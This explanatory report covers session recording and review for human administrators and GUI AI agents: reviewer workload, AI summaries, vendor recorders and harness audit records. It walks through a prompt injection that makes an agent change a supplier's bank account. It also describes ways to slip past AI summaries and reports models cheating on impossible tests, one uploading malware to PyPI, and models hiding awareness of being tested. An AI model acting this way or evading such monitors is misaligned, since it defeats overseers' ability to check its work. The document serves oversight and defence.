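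The scores also depend on suitable data. One Identity asks for at least five sessions with about 200 keystrokes each, under individual usernames. If several people share an administrator account and the gateway does not identify who is using it, the data would mix their habits. The add-on does not use event logs, so it could miss actions that leave no trace in the recording.

### Review and investigation afterwards

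In a routine review, a reviewer checks what each administrator did in a selection of finished sessions against her reason for having access. The reviewer can start with sessions that have high scores or alerts, but should add some chosen at random to find what the software misses.

Investigating an incident is easier because the investigator already knows roughly what to look for. In the forwarding case, the mail server's log shows when the rule changed. The investigator finds the session that was open then and plays it from a few minutes before the change. If the session needed approval, the stored note shows why the authorizer approved it.

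Delinea says that organisations without dedicated staff often put off reviewing recordings until after an incident. It has an interest in making this claim because it sells software to solve the problem, but the amount of video involved makes the claim plausible.

### Who may view a recording

Different people can approve sessions and watch them. One Identity has separate permissions for authorizing a session and for following it, and an organisation can limit either to the sessions of one group of users. CyberArk expects the security and audit teams to review sessions. In Teleport, a standard role lets users view only their own recordings, while the auditor role gives access to everyone's.

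A reviewer should not be a colleague who reports to the same manager as the administrator. The colleague may take the same shortcuts, or may worry about how the manager will react to a complaint about the team. If the manager ordered the action, the manager and the colleague both have a reason to overlook it. The colleague may also expect the administrator to review the colleague's sessions next month.

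However, the administrator's colleagues understand the work best. An auditor may not know whether an odd command is sabotage or the normal way to restart an old database. A sensible compromise is to have an independent reviewer choose the sessions and decide what to report, and ask a colleague for technical explanations.

*AI Session Recording Summaries for SSH, Kubernetes Exec, and Postgres* (Arent, 2025) gives an example in which team members can review their own team's sessions, while compliance staff can review all access to production systems. Review within the team is useful for training and handing over work, but only review by compliance staff provides an independent check.

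### How many reviewers would it take?

Arent, who works for Teleport, estimates that its customers' recorded sessions easily add up to more than 5,000 hours a month. This is a vendor's round number, but it is plausible, since the 100 IT staff in Bravura Security's example would produce about 16,000 hours in a month of 20 working days.

If a reviewer watches recordings for six hours a day and spends the rest of the day on breaks, notes and questions, they watch for 120 hours in a month of 20 working days. The number of full-time reviewers needed is the hours recorded each month, times the share the organisation wants to watch, divided by 120 times the playback speed.

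| Share of 5,000 hours watched | Reviewers at normal speed | Reviewers at fourfold speed |
|---|---|---|
| All | 41.7 | 10.4 |
| 10% | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| 1% | 0.4 | 0.1 |

Even if reviewers watched for eight hours a day without a break, the organisation would need about 31 of them at normal speed, or about eight at four times normal speed.

Arent and Boreddy report in *Automate compliance session review with Teleport and Amazon Bedrock* that some teams employ several people full time to watch recorded sessions. They also state that FedRAMP requires organisations to record and review sessions, although its baselines leave out the session audit control.

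One reviewer could watch a tenth of the recordings at four times normal speed. But if an administrator misbehaved in only one session, a random sample of a tenth would have a 10% chance of including it, and the reviewer would still have to notice the misconduct.

### How well do people watch screens?

No published experiment appears to measure how often reviewers catch misconduct in recordings of administrators. The nearest evidence comes from research on security cameras, attention and medical video.

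Näsholm, Rohlfing and Sauer (2014), in *Pirate Stealth or Inattentional Blindness?*, asked 171 people to watch footage of an alley and describe anything suspicious aloud. About half were soldiers who regularly monitored security cameras, and the rest were students and university staff. Near the end of the footage, a group of people scuffled, appeared to make a drug deal and stole a bicycle. Meanwhile, a woman was visible in the background for nine seconds. In one version she left a suspicious parcel on the ground, and in the other she was dressed as a pirate.

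Afterwards, 66% of the viewers could not report the woman correctly. Viewers of the parcel version did better than viewers of the pirate version, but 55% of them still missed her. The soldiers did no better than the civilians, and results did not differ significantly between two-minute and 43-minute footage. When any mention of a person in the background was counted as correct, 39% of viewers missed her.

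The same could happen with a recorded session. A reviewer following a complicated database repair might overlook a small change to a user's permissions in another window. Unlike a camera operator watching live, the reviewer can pause and rewind, but they have no reason to do so if they haven't noticed anything.

In the pilot test, Näsholm and colleagues told 20 people what to look for, and all of them saw it. This suggests that reviewers will do much better when asked a specific question, such as whether the administrator changed anything unrelated to the fault she was fixing, than when told to look for anything suspicious.

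Reviewers are more likely to overlook misconduct when it is rare. Näsholm and colleagues cite an experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner in which people searched simulated luggage for targets. They missed 7% of the targets when half the bags contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did. Misconduct probably appears in fewer than 1% of most organisations' recordings. At a 30% miss rate, the 10% chance of catching a single bad session in the sample would fall to 7%.

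People also become less attentive the longer they watch. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) traces research on this to Mackworth's experiments, published from 1948 onwards, in which people detected fewer brief targets over time. The decline typically occurs within 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*. The camera experiment did not show this effect, perhaps because the fight at the end revived viewers' attention.

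Researchers disagree about why detection declines. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* discusses evidence that tired observers may still distinguish targets from harmless activity but become more reluctant to report targets. If this happens to session reviewers, managers could help by making doubtful cases easy to report and not criticising reviewers for false alarms.

Reading a capsule endoscopy resembles reviewing a session recording. The patient swallows a small camera, and a doctor spends an average of 50 to 75 minutes watching its video of the intestine. *New Generation Express View* cites a study in which experienced readers found 20% fewer lesions after their first video. Readers also miss more when they speed up the playback, though sources differ on how much. *New Generation Express View* calls the increase unacceptable, while *First Brazilian expert consensus for video capsule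 endoscopy and balloon-assisted enteroscopy* describes a small, measurable decline in detection and supports a limit of 10 frames per second when the reader views one image at a time.

The table's fourfold column is therefore optimistic. An organisation that speeds up playback so it can use fewer reviewers will probably catch less per hour of recording, and nobody seems to have measured how much less for administrator sessions.

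### How much do organisations review?

Reliable figures on how many recorded sessions are reviewed are scarce. Somerford Associates, a reseller, claims in *How Delinea's Iris AI Is Automating the Manual Nightmare of PAM Auditing* that over 90% go unreviewed when organisations rely on spot checks. It gives no source and profits if buyers believe the figure.

Government auditors provide better evidence, though it concerns event logs and audit trails, which take less time to review than video. ANAO's *Interim report key financial controls of major entities*, published by the Australian National Audit Office, covers 27 of the country's largest public bodies in 2025–26. It describes several failures to monitor privileged users:

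- At the environment department, auditors found in 2023–24 that staff had not kept evidence of their reviews, and that some reviewers were at risk of reviewing their own activity. The department has since introduced a new process, which the auditors have yet to test.
- The Department of Veterans' Affairs could not show that it monitored privileged users of two systems at all. It said it relied on another agency, Services Australia. That agency sent it a report of adverse user activity but did not do any monitoring on its behalf.
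- The same department began using a new finance system in November 2025 without controls for logging and monitoring its privileged users.

US inspectors asked the IRS, the federal tax agency, for 13 summary reports on audit logs from September to November 2022. The agency could not provide seven of them, according to Accounting Today's *TIGTA says IRS must improve cybersecurity log management*. More recently, FedScoop reported that the same inspectors found inadequate monitoring of privileged accounts on an IRS data platform that holds taxpayers' records. The IRS already required its staff to use a system that keeps audit trails of administrators' actions.

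Someone may have looked at the logs even if there is no report, but an organisation that cannot show who reviewed a short log is probably not reviewing thousands of hours of video. The IRS case suggests that buying a tool does not ensure that reviews happen.

### AI-written summaries

Vendors now offer AI models that read or watch sessions and summarize them for the reviewer. Teleport announced its version on 24 September 2025. It first covered text terminals and Postgres databases, and the current settings also list desktop sessions.

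Teleport's *Session Recording Summaries* describes how an AI model can review recorded sessions. When a session ends, Teleport checks it against the organisation's policies, which can select sessions by type, user or server. If a policy matches, Teleport sends the recording to the organisation's chosen AI model, such as one from OpenAI or on Amazon Bedrock. The model returns a summary and a risk level of low, medium, high or critical. Teleport stores the summary with the recording and can pass the risk level to the organisation's alert system. In a published example, the model took about 43 seconds to rate a session critical and describe it as theft of credentials and data followed by destruction of evidence.

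The feature is off by default. When it is on, Teleport does not summarise sessions above a size limit, which is 200 kilobytes unless the organisation changes it. An administrator who displayed a list of 50,000 customers, at 20 characters each, would produce a session at least five times the default limit. Someone could do this deliberately to avoid a summary, so an organisation should send every unsummarised session to a human reviewer. Staff cannot request a summary of a particular session or have the model try again.

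Citrix's *AI-powered insights for session recording* samples frames from recorded video and sends them to an AI model in batches. It requires server version 2603, which by the company's usual numbering dates from March 2026. A reviewer selects recordings and a template that describes the user's job and what the model should look for, such as source code or card numbers on the screen. The report contains a summary, charts, and timestamped highlights that open the video at that point. Sessions shorter than 15 minutes get only a basic summary.

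Citrix's settings affect what the model can detect. One sets how often the software samples a frame, and another sets the percentage of pixels that must change before a frame counts as different. Typing an email address into a 200-by-20-pixel box changes at most 0.2% of a Full HD screen. With a threshold of 1%, the software might treat the screens before and after the typing as the same.

Citrix also offers a productivity template, which reports how long an employee spent idle or on social networks. Staff who accepted recording for security may object to this use.

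Neither vendor's instructions include a measured accuracy rate. Teleport cautions that accuracy "may vary", and Citrix does not warrant that the output is accurate. A useful test would be to have staff act out misconduct in otherwise ordinary sessions, then count how often the summaries mention it.

The main worry is that a summary will omit the one step that matters. Suppose the administrator spends three hours repairing the mail system and ten seconds forwarding the director's messages. A summary that she "restored mail delivery and adjusted mailbox settings" would be accurate, but few reviewers would open the recording after reading it. An administrator might also try to mislead the model by displaying text on the screen saying that the session was routine.

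Arent and Boreddy answer that risk scores rank sessions for human review and do not drive automated decisions. The full recording remains available, and without summaries much of it would go unwatched anyway. This is a good argument for adding summaries to existing reviews. It is a weaker argument for replacing those reviews with summaries, which Delinea's promise of "no full playback needed" seems to encourage. When reviewers have time only for the top of the list, sessions with low scores go unreviewed.

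Random checks of low-rated sessions would show how serious the problem is. If reviewers watched 100 of them and found no misconduct, the organisation could be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of low-rated sessions contained any. If they watched about 300 and found none, that limit would fall to 1%. These figures assume that reviewers notice all the misconduct in the sessions they watch, which the camera experiment gives good reason to doubt.

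### What an agent's operator could copy

A harness can pause a GUI agent for approval and store the authorizer's name and reason, much as a gateway does for a connection. It can also request approval for a single action. Veeam's *Four-Eyes Authorization* describes this for backup software, where an administrator's request to delete backups waits until a second administrator approves or rejects it. This suits agents well because the harness receives the exact action before performing it, so the authorizer can see that the agent is about to click "Delete" and on which account. After a long wait, the harness should take a new screenshot, since the screen may have changed.

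Live viewing with the power to end a session also needs no redesign for GUI agents. Teleport's option to pause a session needs more care, because it discards anything typed during the pause. The harness would have to stop sending input during a pause, or the agent might continue as if the text had arrived.

The rule that the requester and authorizer must have different usernames would have to change for agents. If an agent has its own login, the employee who gave it the task has a different username, so she could approve what is in effect her own request. The gateway should instead check that the authorizer is not the person who set the task.

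Random sampling and investigation after an incident can work the same way for agents as for people, as long as the reviewer doesn't report to the manager whose team runs the agent.

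## What do GUI-agent products record today, and what do they leave out?

Microsoft, AWS and several browser services now include a recorder, so companies that run GUI agents do not always have to build their own. These products usually keep screenshots or page changes and a list of the agent's actions. They keep less of the information the model had when it chose those actions, and an investigator needs that information to explain a mistake.

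### Microsoft Copilot Studio

Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, has a "computer use" feature that lets an agent operate websites and desktop programs. As of February 2026, Microsoft's preview documentation described two records of each run. The first is the agent's transcript, a step-by-step log with the model's reasoning messages and a screenshot for each action. The second is a more detailed log in Dataverse, Microsoft's business database. The documentation is marked as subject to change, so customers should check the settings below against the current version.

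The detailed log includes a "session replay", a series of screenshots that a reviewer steps through. The replay therefore has the same gaps as any recorder that captures the screen only when something happens. The log also gives each action's type, screen coordinates and time; the instruction text and inputs; the websites and programs the agent opened; and the machine, login and credentials it used.

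Companies can choose from three levels of detail: "All data" (the default), "Data without screenshots", and "Minimal", which currently does the same as "Data without screenshots". None of these settings affects the transcript, which keeps its own screenshots, so a company that chose "Data without screenshots" to protect its customers' privacy could still be storing screenshots of their details.

Microsoft keeps the detailed log for seven days by default. Customers can extend this to almost 64 years or keep the log forever. A week is too short for many investigations, since a supplier may not notice a missing payment for a month. Swift, by comparison, requires its logs to be kept for 12 months. Customers can also export the log of a single run or send run logs to Purview, Microsoft's compliance service.

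### Amazon WorkSpaces for AI agents

Amazon WorkSpaces for AI agents gives each agent its own cloud desktop. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, suggests using it for insurance claims, patient records and trade settlement in *Announcing general availability of Amazon WorkSpaces for AI agents* (2026). AWS added session replay as a public preview in November 2026, according to Kerravala's *AWS re:Invent 2026* (2026).

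AWS's *AgentAccessConfig*, a reference page for developers, describes an optional session replay. AWS combines a session's screenshots into a video and adds a transcript and a report. It delivers all three to the customer's cloud storage, so the customer decides how long to keep them. The customer can also supply the key that encrypts these files while AWS processes them.

The AWS service captures the screen just before each action, according to a Korean news report by 최 (2026), *'누구 대신 일했나' 남긴다⋯AWS, 기업용 AI 에이전트에 업무 과정 기록 기능 도입*. A reviewer would therefore see the result of an action only in the screenshot taken before the next one. If the agent's last action is to click "Save", the replay might not show whether the program saved the change or displayed an error. The transcript is an AI-written summary of the work.

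The same report says AWS lets an agent sign in on behalf of an employee and receive that employee's permissions, but authenticates the two separately and logs both identities. An investigator can then see which agent acted and for whom.

AWS also lets customers store the individual screenshots. According to AWS's May 2026 guide, *Learn more about agents accessing WorkSpaces*, the service uploads them with the agent's credentials, which must include permission to write to the storage. That permission usually also allows existing files to be overwritten, unless the customer has turned on versioning or a retention lock. If the model could reach those credentials, it might be able to replace its own screenshots, so a customer should turn on one of these protections.

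AWS states on its product page that CloudTrail, its log of activity in a customer's account, records every tool call (a request from the agent, such as a click or typing). According to its guide, customers must first set up CloudTrail to log this type of event. A company that read only the product page might discover after an incident that it had no record of the agent's clicks.

People can also watch an agent live. AWS's *Get started providing agents with access to WorkSpaces Applications* describes a mode in which an observer can stop the agent with a button at the top of the screen. The agent must then start a new session to continue.

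### Recorders in hosted browsers

Some agents work only in web pages and use a browser that a cloud company runs. These browsers often record changes to the page's structure, known as the document object model (DOM), and replay the session by rebuilding the page from those changes. This takes less storage than video and gives reviewers the page's text without OCR.

AgentCore Browser, another AWS product, records DOM changes, clicks, scrolling, form entries, error messages and network requests. AWS's *Session Recording and Replay* describes a viewer that lets a reviewer jump to a particular page or action. The network requests are particularly useful because they can show what the browser sent to a website even if nothing changed on the screen.

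A person can watch an AgentCore session live and take control of the browser. AWS lists a time, a method and details for each recorded action, but not who was in control. If both the agent and a supervisor clicked during a session, an investigator may need another record to tell their clicks apart.

Cloudflare's *Session recording* describes a similar feature, still in beta, for its hosted browser. A developer must request a recording for each session. Cloudflare limits recordings to two hours and deletes them 30 days after the session ends.

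Cloudflare's recorder also leaves a blank space for anything a page draws on a canvas, which some online editors use for whole documents. It does not record frames that load content from another site. By default, it hides the contents of every input field, which protects passwords but could prevent a reviewer from seeing an account number the agent typed.

Browserless, another hosted browser service, keeps recordings for a period that depends on the customer's plan. Browserless' *Session Replay* lists periods from one day on the free plan to 90 days on the Scale plan. Organisations that need recordings for longer would need to copy them elsewhere before the service deletes them.

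### The products compared

Teleport does not make a GUI agent, but it can record and summarise an agent's session as it would a person's if the agent reaches a server or desktop through Teleport. The recording would not include the agent's prompt.

| Product | Capture | Search | Protection | Retention | Reviewer access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | Screenshots, actions, coordinates, instruction and credentials used | Reviewers open one run at a time | Customers can send a copy of run logs to Purview | Seven days by default; can be unlimited | Activity page, export or Purview |
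| AWS WorkSpaces for AI agents | Video made from screenshots, transcript and report | Reviewers can read the transcript | Customer's own storage, with an optional encryption key for processing | The customer decides | Stored files, with optional live viewing and a stop button |
| AWS AgentCore Browser | Page changes, actions, errors and network requests | Lists of pages and actions linked to the replay | Customer's own storage | The customer decides | Replay, and live viewing with takeover |
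| Cloudflare hosted browser | Page changes, mouse and keyboard events | Timeline, or event data that customers can download | Hides the contents of input fields | 30 days | Dashboard or download |
| Teleport | Terminal, database and desktop sessions | AI summaries and risk levels | Synchronous mode ends a session that it cannot record | Varies with the installation | Auditors see all recordings; a standard role sees only its own |

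### What a perfect screen recording would lack

Better screen recording would fill only some of these gaps. Even an uninterrupted recording of every pixel on an agent's desktop would lack five kinds of information.

The agent's prompt, which includes the request and the developer's standing instructions, may never appear on its desktop. Without the prompt, a reviewer cannot tell whether the agent disobeyed or did as someone asked. Microsoft does include the instruction text in its detailed log.

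Microsoft's list of recorded details includes the machine's name but not the model's version. The version matters because a company may switch to a newer model, which may treat the same request differently. The harness's version matters too, since a change in how it shortens old messages can change what the agent does.

The **model's context** is everything the harness sends the model for its next decision. It can include a summary of earlier steps, notes from an earlier session, or text from a page's code that no person would see. It may also lack text that appeared on the screen, for example because the harness dropped an older screenshot to save space.

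A person may use a chat program on another computer to approve an agent's action. The record should show what the person approved and how many times the agent used that approval. Otherwise, if an agent crashed, restarted and paid an invoice twice on one approval, both payments would look authorised.

Some effects of an agent's actions never appear on the screen. AWS lets customers give an agent tools that act on a program directly instead of through clicks. An agent could use one to delete a file while its desktop showed an unrelated spreadsheet.

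### Recording what moves through the harness

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes recording most of this missing information in the harness, which moves information between four places: the model's current context, the session history, a memory that lasts between sessions, and the outside world of files and programs. The paper calls each movement a state transfer and attaches an "audit point" to it, which specifies what the harness should record and check.

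| Transfer | What happens | What the harness records |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | The agent reads a page or screenshot | Its source, how far to trust it, and a fingerprint of the content |
| Context assembly | The harness loads rules, tool descriptions and memories | Fingerprints of each, and why it admitted each memory |
| Compaction | The harness shortens a long history | The user's rules that the shorter version kept or dropped |
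| Memory write | The agent saves something for later sessions | Where the information came from and who saved it |
| Consolidation | The harness merges saved memories | The sources, their authority and any entries it replaced |
| Action | The agent changes something | The details, the time, the element clicked, the approval and how often the agent has used it |
| Rollback | The harness undoes some steps | The saved states it restored, and effects that had already taken place |
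| Delegation | The agent gives part of the task to another agent | The task, the permissions and the result |

These transfers can go wrong in three ways. They can let in unchecked content, such as a prompt injection. They can lose information in a rewrite. In one set of tests that Shah and Kathrotia cite, programs that shortened an agent's history kept only 17% of the user's rules on average. Transfers can also restore an earlier state incompletely. In another study, an abandoned step still changed the model's decision in 25 of 63 cases because the model's server had kept data from that step, even though the harness had removed the text.

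The harness writes the records rather than the model, because the model may be wrong about what it read or why it acted. The records form a hash chain in storage that the agent cannot change. Each piece of content has a label for its source, and the label has to stay attached whenever the content is rewritten. If the harness summarises a stranger's email together with the user's request and drops the labels, the email's instructions may later look like the user's own.

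Ordinary code can make most of the checks, such as comparing two fingerprints or confirming that an invoice number still appears in a summary. But a summary may reword a rule, and judging whether the meaning is the same requires another AI model, which an attacker's text could also mislead. Shah and Kathrotia therefore suggest extracting the user's rules before the agent reads anything from outside.

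### The 240 test runs

Shah and Kathrotia built a harness component that writes these records and tested it on 240 multi-step runs. Half were harmless. They put a fault into each of the other 120, with 20 runs for each of six types:

- a planted instruction with a false label for its source
- a user's rule lost in compaction
- a memory that lost the limits on its authority
- an approval used again after a rollback
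- a rollback that left old data on the model's server
- a second agent that exceeded its permissions or received tainted data

The paper compares its records with two simpler logs. One follows OpenTelemetry, a common standard for tracing software, and the other lists only the agent's tool calls. The table converts the paper's percentages into numbers of runs.

| Record | Faulty runs detected, of 120 | Harmless runs wrongly flagged, of 120 | Faulty step correctly identified, of 120 |
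|---|---|---|---|
| OpenTelemetry trace | 28 | 42 | 13 |
| Tool calls only | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Transfer records, ordinary code checks only | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| Full transfer records | 118 | 0 | 118 |

The OpenTelemetry trace led to false alarms on harmless runs because it had no lasting record of approvals, so permitted actions looked suspicious. In each of the ten faults that ordinary code missed, a summary had dropped a rule without also losing an identifiable name or number.

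The links between each piece of content and its sources mattered most. With them removed from the full record, the system identified the correct step in only 58 runs, compared with 78 without the details of approvals and server data and 100 without the before-and-after comparisons for each rewrite.

These results are good evidence that an investigator needs the extra fields, but they give little indication of how many faults the system would catch in practice, because Shah and Kathrotia chose faults that their records were designed to reveal and that the simpler logs lacked the fields to show. They also acknowledge as an open problem that a real attacker could steer the agent towards a route that the harness does not log.

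Recording added little overhead. Writing and checking a record typically took 12 to 23 microseconds for seven of the eight transfers, and about 82 microseconds for compaction. The average record was 524 bytes. These times exclude checks that call another model, which take much longer.

### Why screenshots are harder to audit

Shah and Kathrotia did not test live GUI agents, and they say the evidence for these agents is thinner than for coding agents. Their design needs several changes to work with an agent that reads a screen.

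Assigning trust is harder because one screenshot can contain text from several sources. An email program may show a manager's message beside a stranger's, and a hash of the whole screenshot does not distinguish them. To separate them, the harness can match screen positions to the page's structure or the operating system's window data. It can also treat the entire screen as untrusted, which is safer but could make the agent ask for approval so often that people stop reading the requests.

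The harness must also save the original screenshots, because it can't recapture a screen that has changed, though it can often retrieve a command's output again. A thousand text records take about half a megabyte, while a thousand screenshots take from hundreds of megabytes to several gigabytes. Shah and Kathrotia suggest saving only the relevant part of each screenshot or the changes between screenshots. But cropping might remove the planted instruction that investigators need to find, if it was in a part that seemed irrelevant.

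A harness cannot recall a sent email or withdraw a submitted form, so some harnesses predict an action's outcome before taking it. Shah and Kathrotia suggest logging the proposed action, the prediction and the decision to proceed, so that a reviewer could later see whether the system had predicted any harm that followed.

### An example: the supplier's new bank account

Suppose a clerk asks an agent to enter 60 invoices into the company's accounting system and tells it not to change any supplier's details without asking her. After 40 invoices, the harness replaces the earlier history with a summary that omits her rule. Invoice 52 contains an instruction in small print to update the supplier's bank account to one ending 9026 before processing. The agent opens the supplier's record, replaces the account ending 4471, clicks "Save" and moves on to invoice 53. A month later, the real supplier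 complains that it has not been paid.

**The application's own log** is the best place to start. If the accounting system logs old and new values, the log shows that the account number changed from 4471 to 9026 at 2.32 pm under the clerk's login. This is strong evidence that the change took effect. But if the agent shared her login, the log does not show which of them made the change.

*Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) describes a way to solve this problem in AWS's CloudTrail for coding agents that run on engineers' laptops. Many of these agents already put a session number in the settings they pass to other programs. A login service can add that number to the engineer's credentials, so it appears in the CloudTrail log. With a similar number in the accounting system's log, the investigator could find the right session directly. The method relies on the agent's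 software identifying itself, which Steele considers reasonable because agents generally don't try to hide.

The video shows invoice 52, the supplier's record and the new number. An attentive reviewer might read the small print and suspect a prompt injection, but the video does not prove that the agent acted on it, because the clerk could have sent the same instruction in a chat window on her own computer. Cloudflare's default masking would also hide the new number, and Copilot Studio, at its default retention setting, would have deleted the detailed log three weeks before the supplier complained.

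**The action trace** shows that the agent, rather than the clerk, typed the number and clicked "Save". The trace may also contain the agent's stated reasoning, such as "The supplier has new bank details, so I will update the record first." Here the agent states the attacker's claim as fact and doesn't mention where it found the claim.

If the harness keeps a **context record** of the kind Shah and Kathrotia propose, that record provides most of the explanation. It contains the clerk's original request and shows that the summary left out her rule. It also labels the invoice's text as coming from outside the company, links the number the agent typed to that text, and has an empty approval field.

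The investigator now knows about two failures that need different fixes. The company could require a person to approve every change to bank details, and the harness's developer could stop the harness from shortening the user's rules. The record does not prove that the agent would have refused if it had still had the rule. To test this, the investigator could restore the rule and rerun the step many times with the same model version, but only if someone recorded the version.

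None of the four records necessarily shows whether the company paid the attacker. The investigator would have to get that from the payment system or the bank.

### When a record is good enough for a verdict

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets out five conditions a record must meet before an auditor can reach a defensible verdict. It argues that each condition can fail even if the other four hold.

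| Dimension | The auditor's question | The answer in the bank-details example |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The agent replaced one account number with another |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The harness had shortened the history, and the agent did not ask for approval |
| Policy checkability | Can the auditor decide whether it broke a rule? | Yes, if the record covers approvals |
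| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | The trail runs from the clerk to the agent, the harness and the invoice's author |
| Evidence integrity | Can the auditor trust the record? | This depends on who could have changed it |

For action recoverability, Nian and colleagues measure how many relevant actions appear in the record and how many of the necessary details survive for each one. A trace that recorded every time the agent typed something but left out the text would score perfectly on the first measure without showing the new account number.

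Lifecycle coverage is whether a record includes retries, refusals and approvals. If the accounting system had rejected the agent's first attempt to change the account, and the agent had then found another menu that allowed it, a log of successful changes would show one ordinary edit. A complete record would also include the rejected attempt, so a reviewer could see that the agent had worked around a restriction.

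The third condition matters most in practice to anyone designing a log. When an auditor checks a rule, they may find that the agent complied, find that it violated the rule, or be unable to decide. Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field that none of the relevant records contains, the auditor can never decide, however many events the system logs. They acknowledge that the proof is simple, but companies can apply it by writing down their rules, listing the fields each rule needs, and then checking whether a product records them.

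Copilot Studio's detailed log, for example, records how many times a run escalated to a person. If the count for the run with 60 invoices were one, the auditor could not tell from that whether the escalation concerned the bank account or a blurred invoice. She would need a record of the approval itself, with its time and the action it covered.

Nian and colleagues rank evidence integrity on four levels. At level 0, anyone with access can change entries without detection. Level 1 uses append-only logs, level 2 uses hash chains, and level 3 uses digital signatures. Microsoft's, AWS's and Cloudflare's pages on replay do not describe hash chains or signatures for their recordings. A customer could raise the integrity level by copying each recording to write-once storage as soon as the session ends.

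Nian and colleagues accept that their measure of lifecycle coverage cannot by itself distinguish an approval that never happened from one that the system failed to record. They treat this as an open problem, but suggest that the harness could mark the start and end of each phase so that a missing approval would leave a visible gap. They argue for the five conditions but do not test whether auditors who use them reach better verdicts.

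## Which assumptions about human administrators fail for agents?

An agent's record can meet all five of these conditions and still be less useful to an employer than a recording of a person, because session recording also relies on facts about people. An administrator can lose her job, types in her own rhythm, goes home at night and can answer questions the next morning. None of this is quite true of an agent, though an auditor can sometimes get something better from one.

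### Deterrence

Employers hope that people who know they are being recorded will behave better. Some of the best field evidence on this comes from *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013), which studied 392 US restaurants that installed software to catch waiters stealing. The software searched sales records for well-known tricks, such as cancelling a sale after pocketing the customer's cash, and sent managers a weekly report of the most blatant cases. The vendor installed it in one restaurant after another on a schedule unrelated to theft, so the study could compare the change at each restaurant with the trend at restaurants that were still waiting.

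Theft that the software could identify fell by 22%, or $24 a week per restaurant, mostly because existing waiters changed their behaviour. Waiters with a record of theft were more likely to leave, but seldom within two weeks of a report to their manager, so they probably left by choice. Some waiters may have switched to tricks the software did not look for, but revenue rose by about 7%, which would be surprising if waiters had found other ways to steal as much. Pierce and colleagues also describe a call-centre experiment by Nagin and colleagues, in which a higher risk of audits led some workers to invent fewer donations.

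Even so, most of the identifiable theft continued. Monitoring can also backfire. *Workplace Surveillance*, a research summary from Ethical Systems, cites studies in which harmful behaviour at work was sometimes higher under monitoring. Deterrence is therefore a modest benefit even with people.

An agent has no job to lose, and Teleport tells customers that any policy relying on deterrence is "useless" against agents. An experiment suggests this is overstated. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) gave the model Claude Sonnet 5.5 programming tasks whose tests no correct program could pass, so the model could pass only by cheating. He then added one sentence to the model's instructions and repeated the same 60 tasks.

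| Added sentence | Tasks on which the model cheated, of 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 22 |
| An AI reviewer will read the full transcript | 8 |
| A person will review the work | 6 |
| "This session is recorded." | 6 |
| Do not special-case tests to make them pass | 1 |

The last three sentences had little or no effect on honest work. With each of them, the model passed 28 or 29 of 30 ordinary tasks, compared with 29 before.

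The plain rule worked best although it mentions no observer, so the notices may work mainly by reminding the model what the user wants. A follow-up test is consistent with this. Ghosh told the model that its session was recorded but gave it a second tool, which he falsely described as unrecorded. Someone who feared only detection would use that tool to cheat. The model cheated on 4 of 60 tasks, never using that tool to write the cheat, compared with 6 tasks with the recording notice alone and 24 with no notice. The test was too small to rule out that offering the second tool led to some more cheating, and it covered one model on short programming tasks, with no graphical interface.

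A notice may also become less effective during a long session. Anthropic investigated a security exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 was told it had no internet access but had it because of a misconfiguration. The model uploaded malicious software to PyPI, a public library of Python code, and 15 outside systems installed it. The investigators later reran parts of the session with a reminder of which systems the model could touch. The model stopped at once 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing in its input, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. A harness could therefore repeat important rules just before risky actions instead of giving them only at the start.

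If a notice can improve behaviour, so can signs that a session is a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites figures from the UK's AI Security Institute on how often models recognise tests. When asked afterwards, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of tests, up from 12.5% for its predecessor. But it mentioned being tested without being asked in only 2.3% of cases, down from 11.0%. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports a similar gap in six open models. The models' internal activity differed between test questions and ordinary conversations, yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of this.

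A reviewer therefore can't tell from an agent's stated reasoning whether it treated the session as a test. An organisation that tests an agent before giving it real work should use the same recording notice in both settings and give more weight to recordings of the real work. Changes in tone are weaker evidence. *AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (Covas and Hidalgo Toledo, 2026) found that GPT-5.2 agents varied their vocabulary more when their instructions said someone was monitoring them, but the study did not measure misconduct.

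Recording can still deter the people who use or develop an agent. An employee who gives it an improper task, or a developer who removes a safeguard, has as much to lose as any administrator if the record identifies them.

### Identity

PAM systems are meant to connect each recording to one accountable person. This often fails with agents because, as Teleport notes, they often use the same credentials and permissions as the person who started them. The recording then identifies an employee who may have been away from the computer. Palo Alto Networks' *Secure AI Agents* (2026), a vendor's article, recommends logging which agent acted and for which user, partly because the user may not know about everything the agent did.

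Those two names are not enough, because somebody else usually decided what the agent could do. In the example of the supplier's bank account, the record should separate three parties:

| Party | What the record should contain | What it would show in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Its own identity, its version and a number for the run | The agent changed the supplier's account |
| User | The person who set the task, and the request | The clerk asked it to enter 60 invoices |
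| Operator | Whoever set its permissions and standing instructions | The company let it edit supplier records without approval |

If the record contained only the clerk's login, she might take the blame for a permission the operator chose. Some products already log the agent and the employee separately, but many organisations will have older systems that record a single username.

An investigator who has only that username may be able to tell from the recorded typing and mouse data whether the clerk or an agent was controlling the session. *FP-Agent* (Ethan Wang, 2026) compared seven AI browsing agents with people booking flights, shopping and using a forum. Typing, scrolling and mouse movement distinguished the agents from the people and from one another. The method detected all seven agents, while Cloudflare's bot detection caught one.

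But such evidence identifies only the product, not who set its task or which copy ran. It can also fail to distinguish an agent from a person. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) found that most agents used the keyboard more than the mouse, but one, Skyvern, behaved much like a person. A developer could also add random pauses to make an agent look human.

Agents are easier to identify than people if an organisation plans for it. Few administrators would put up with a new account for every job, but the organisation can give an agent a new credential for each task and revoke it when the task ends, so that every log entry can be traced to one request.

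### Normal behaviour

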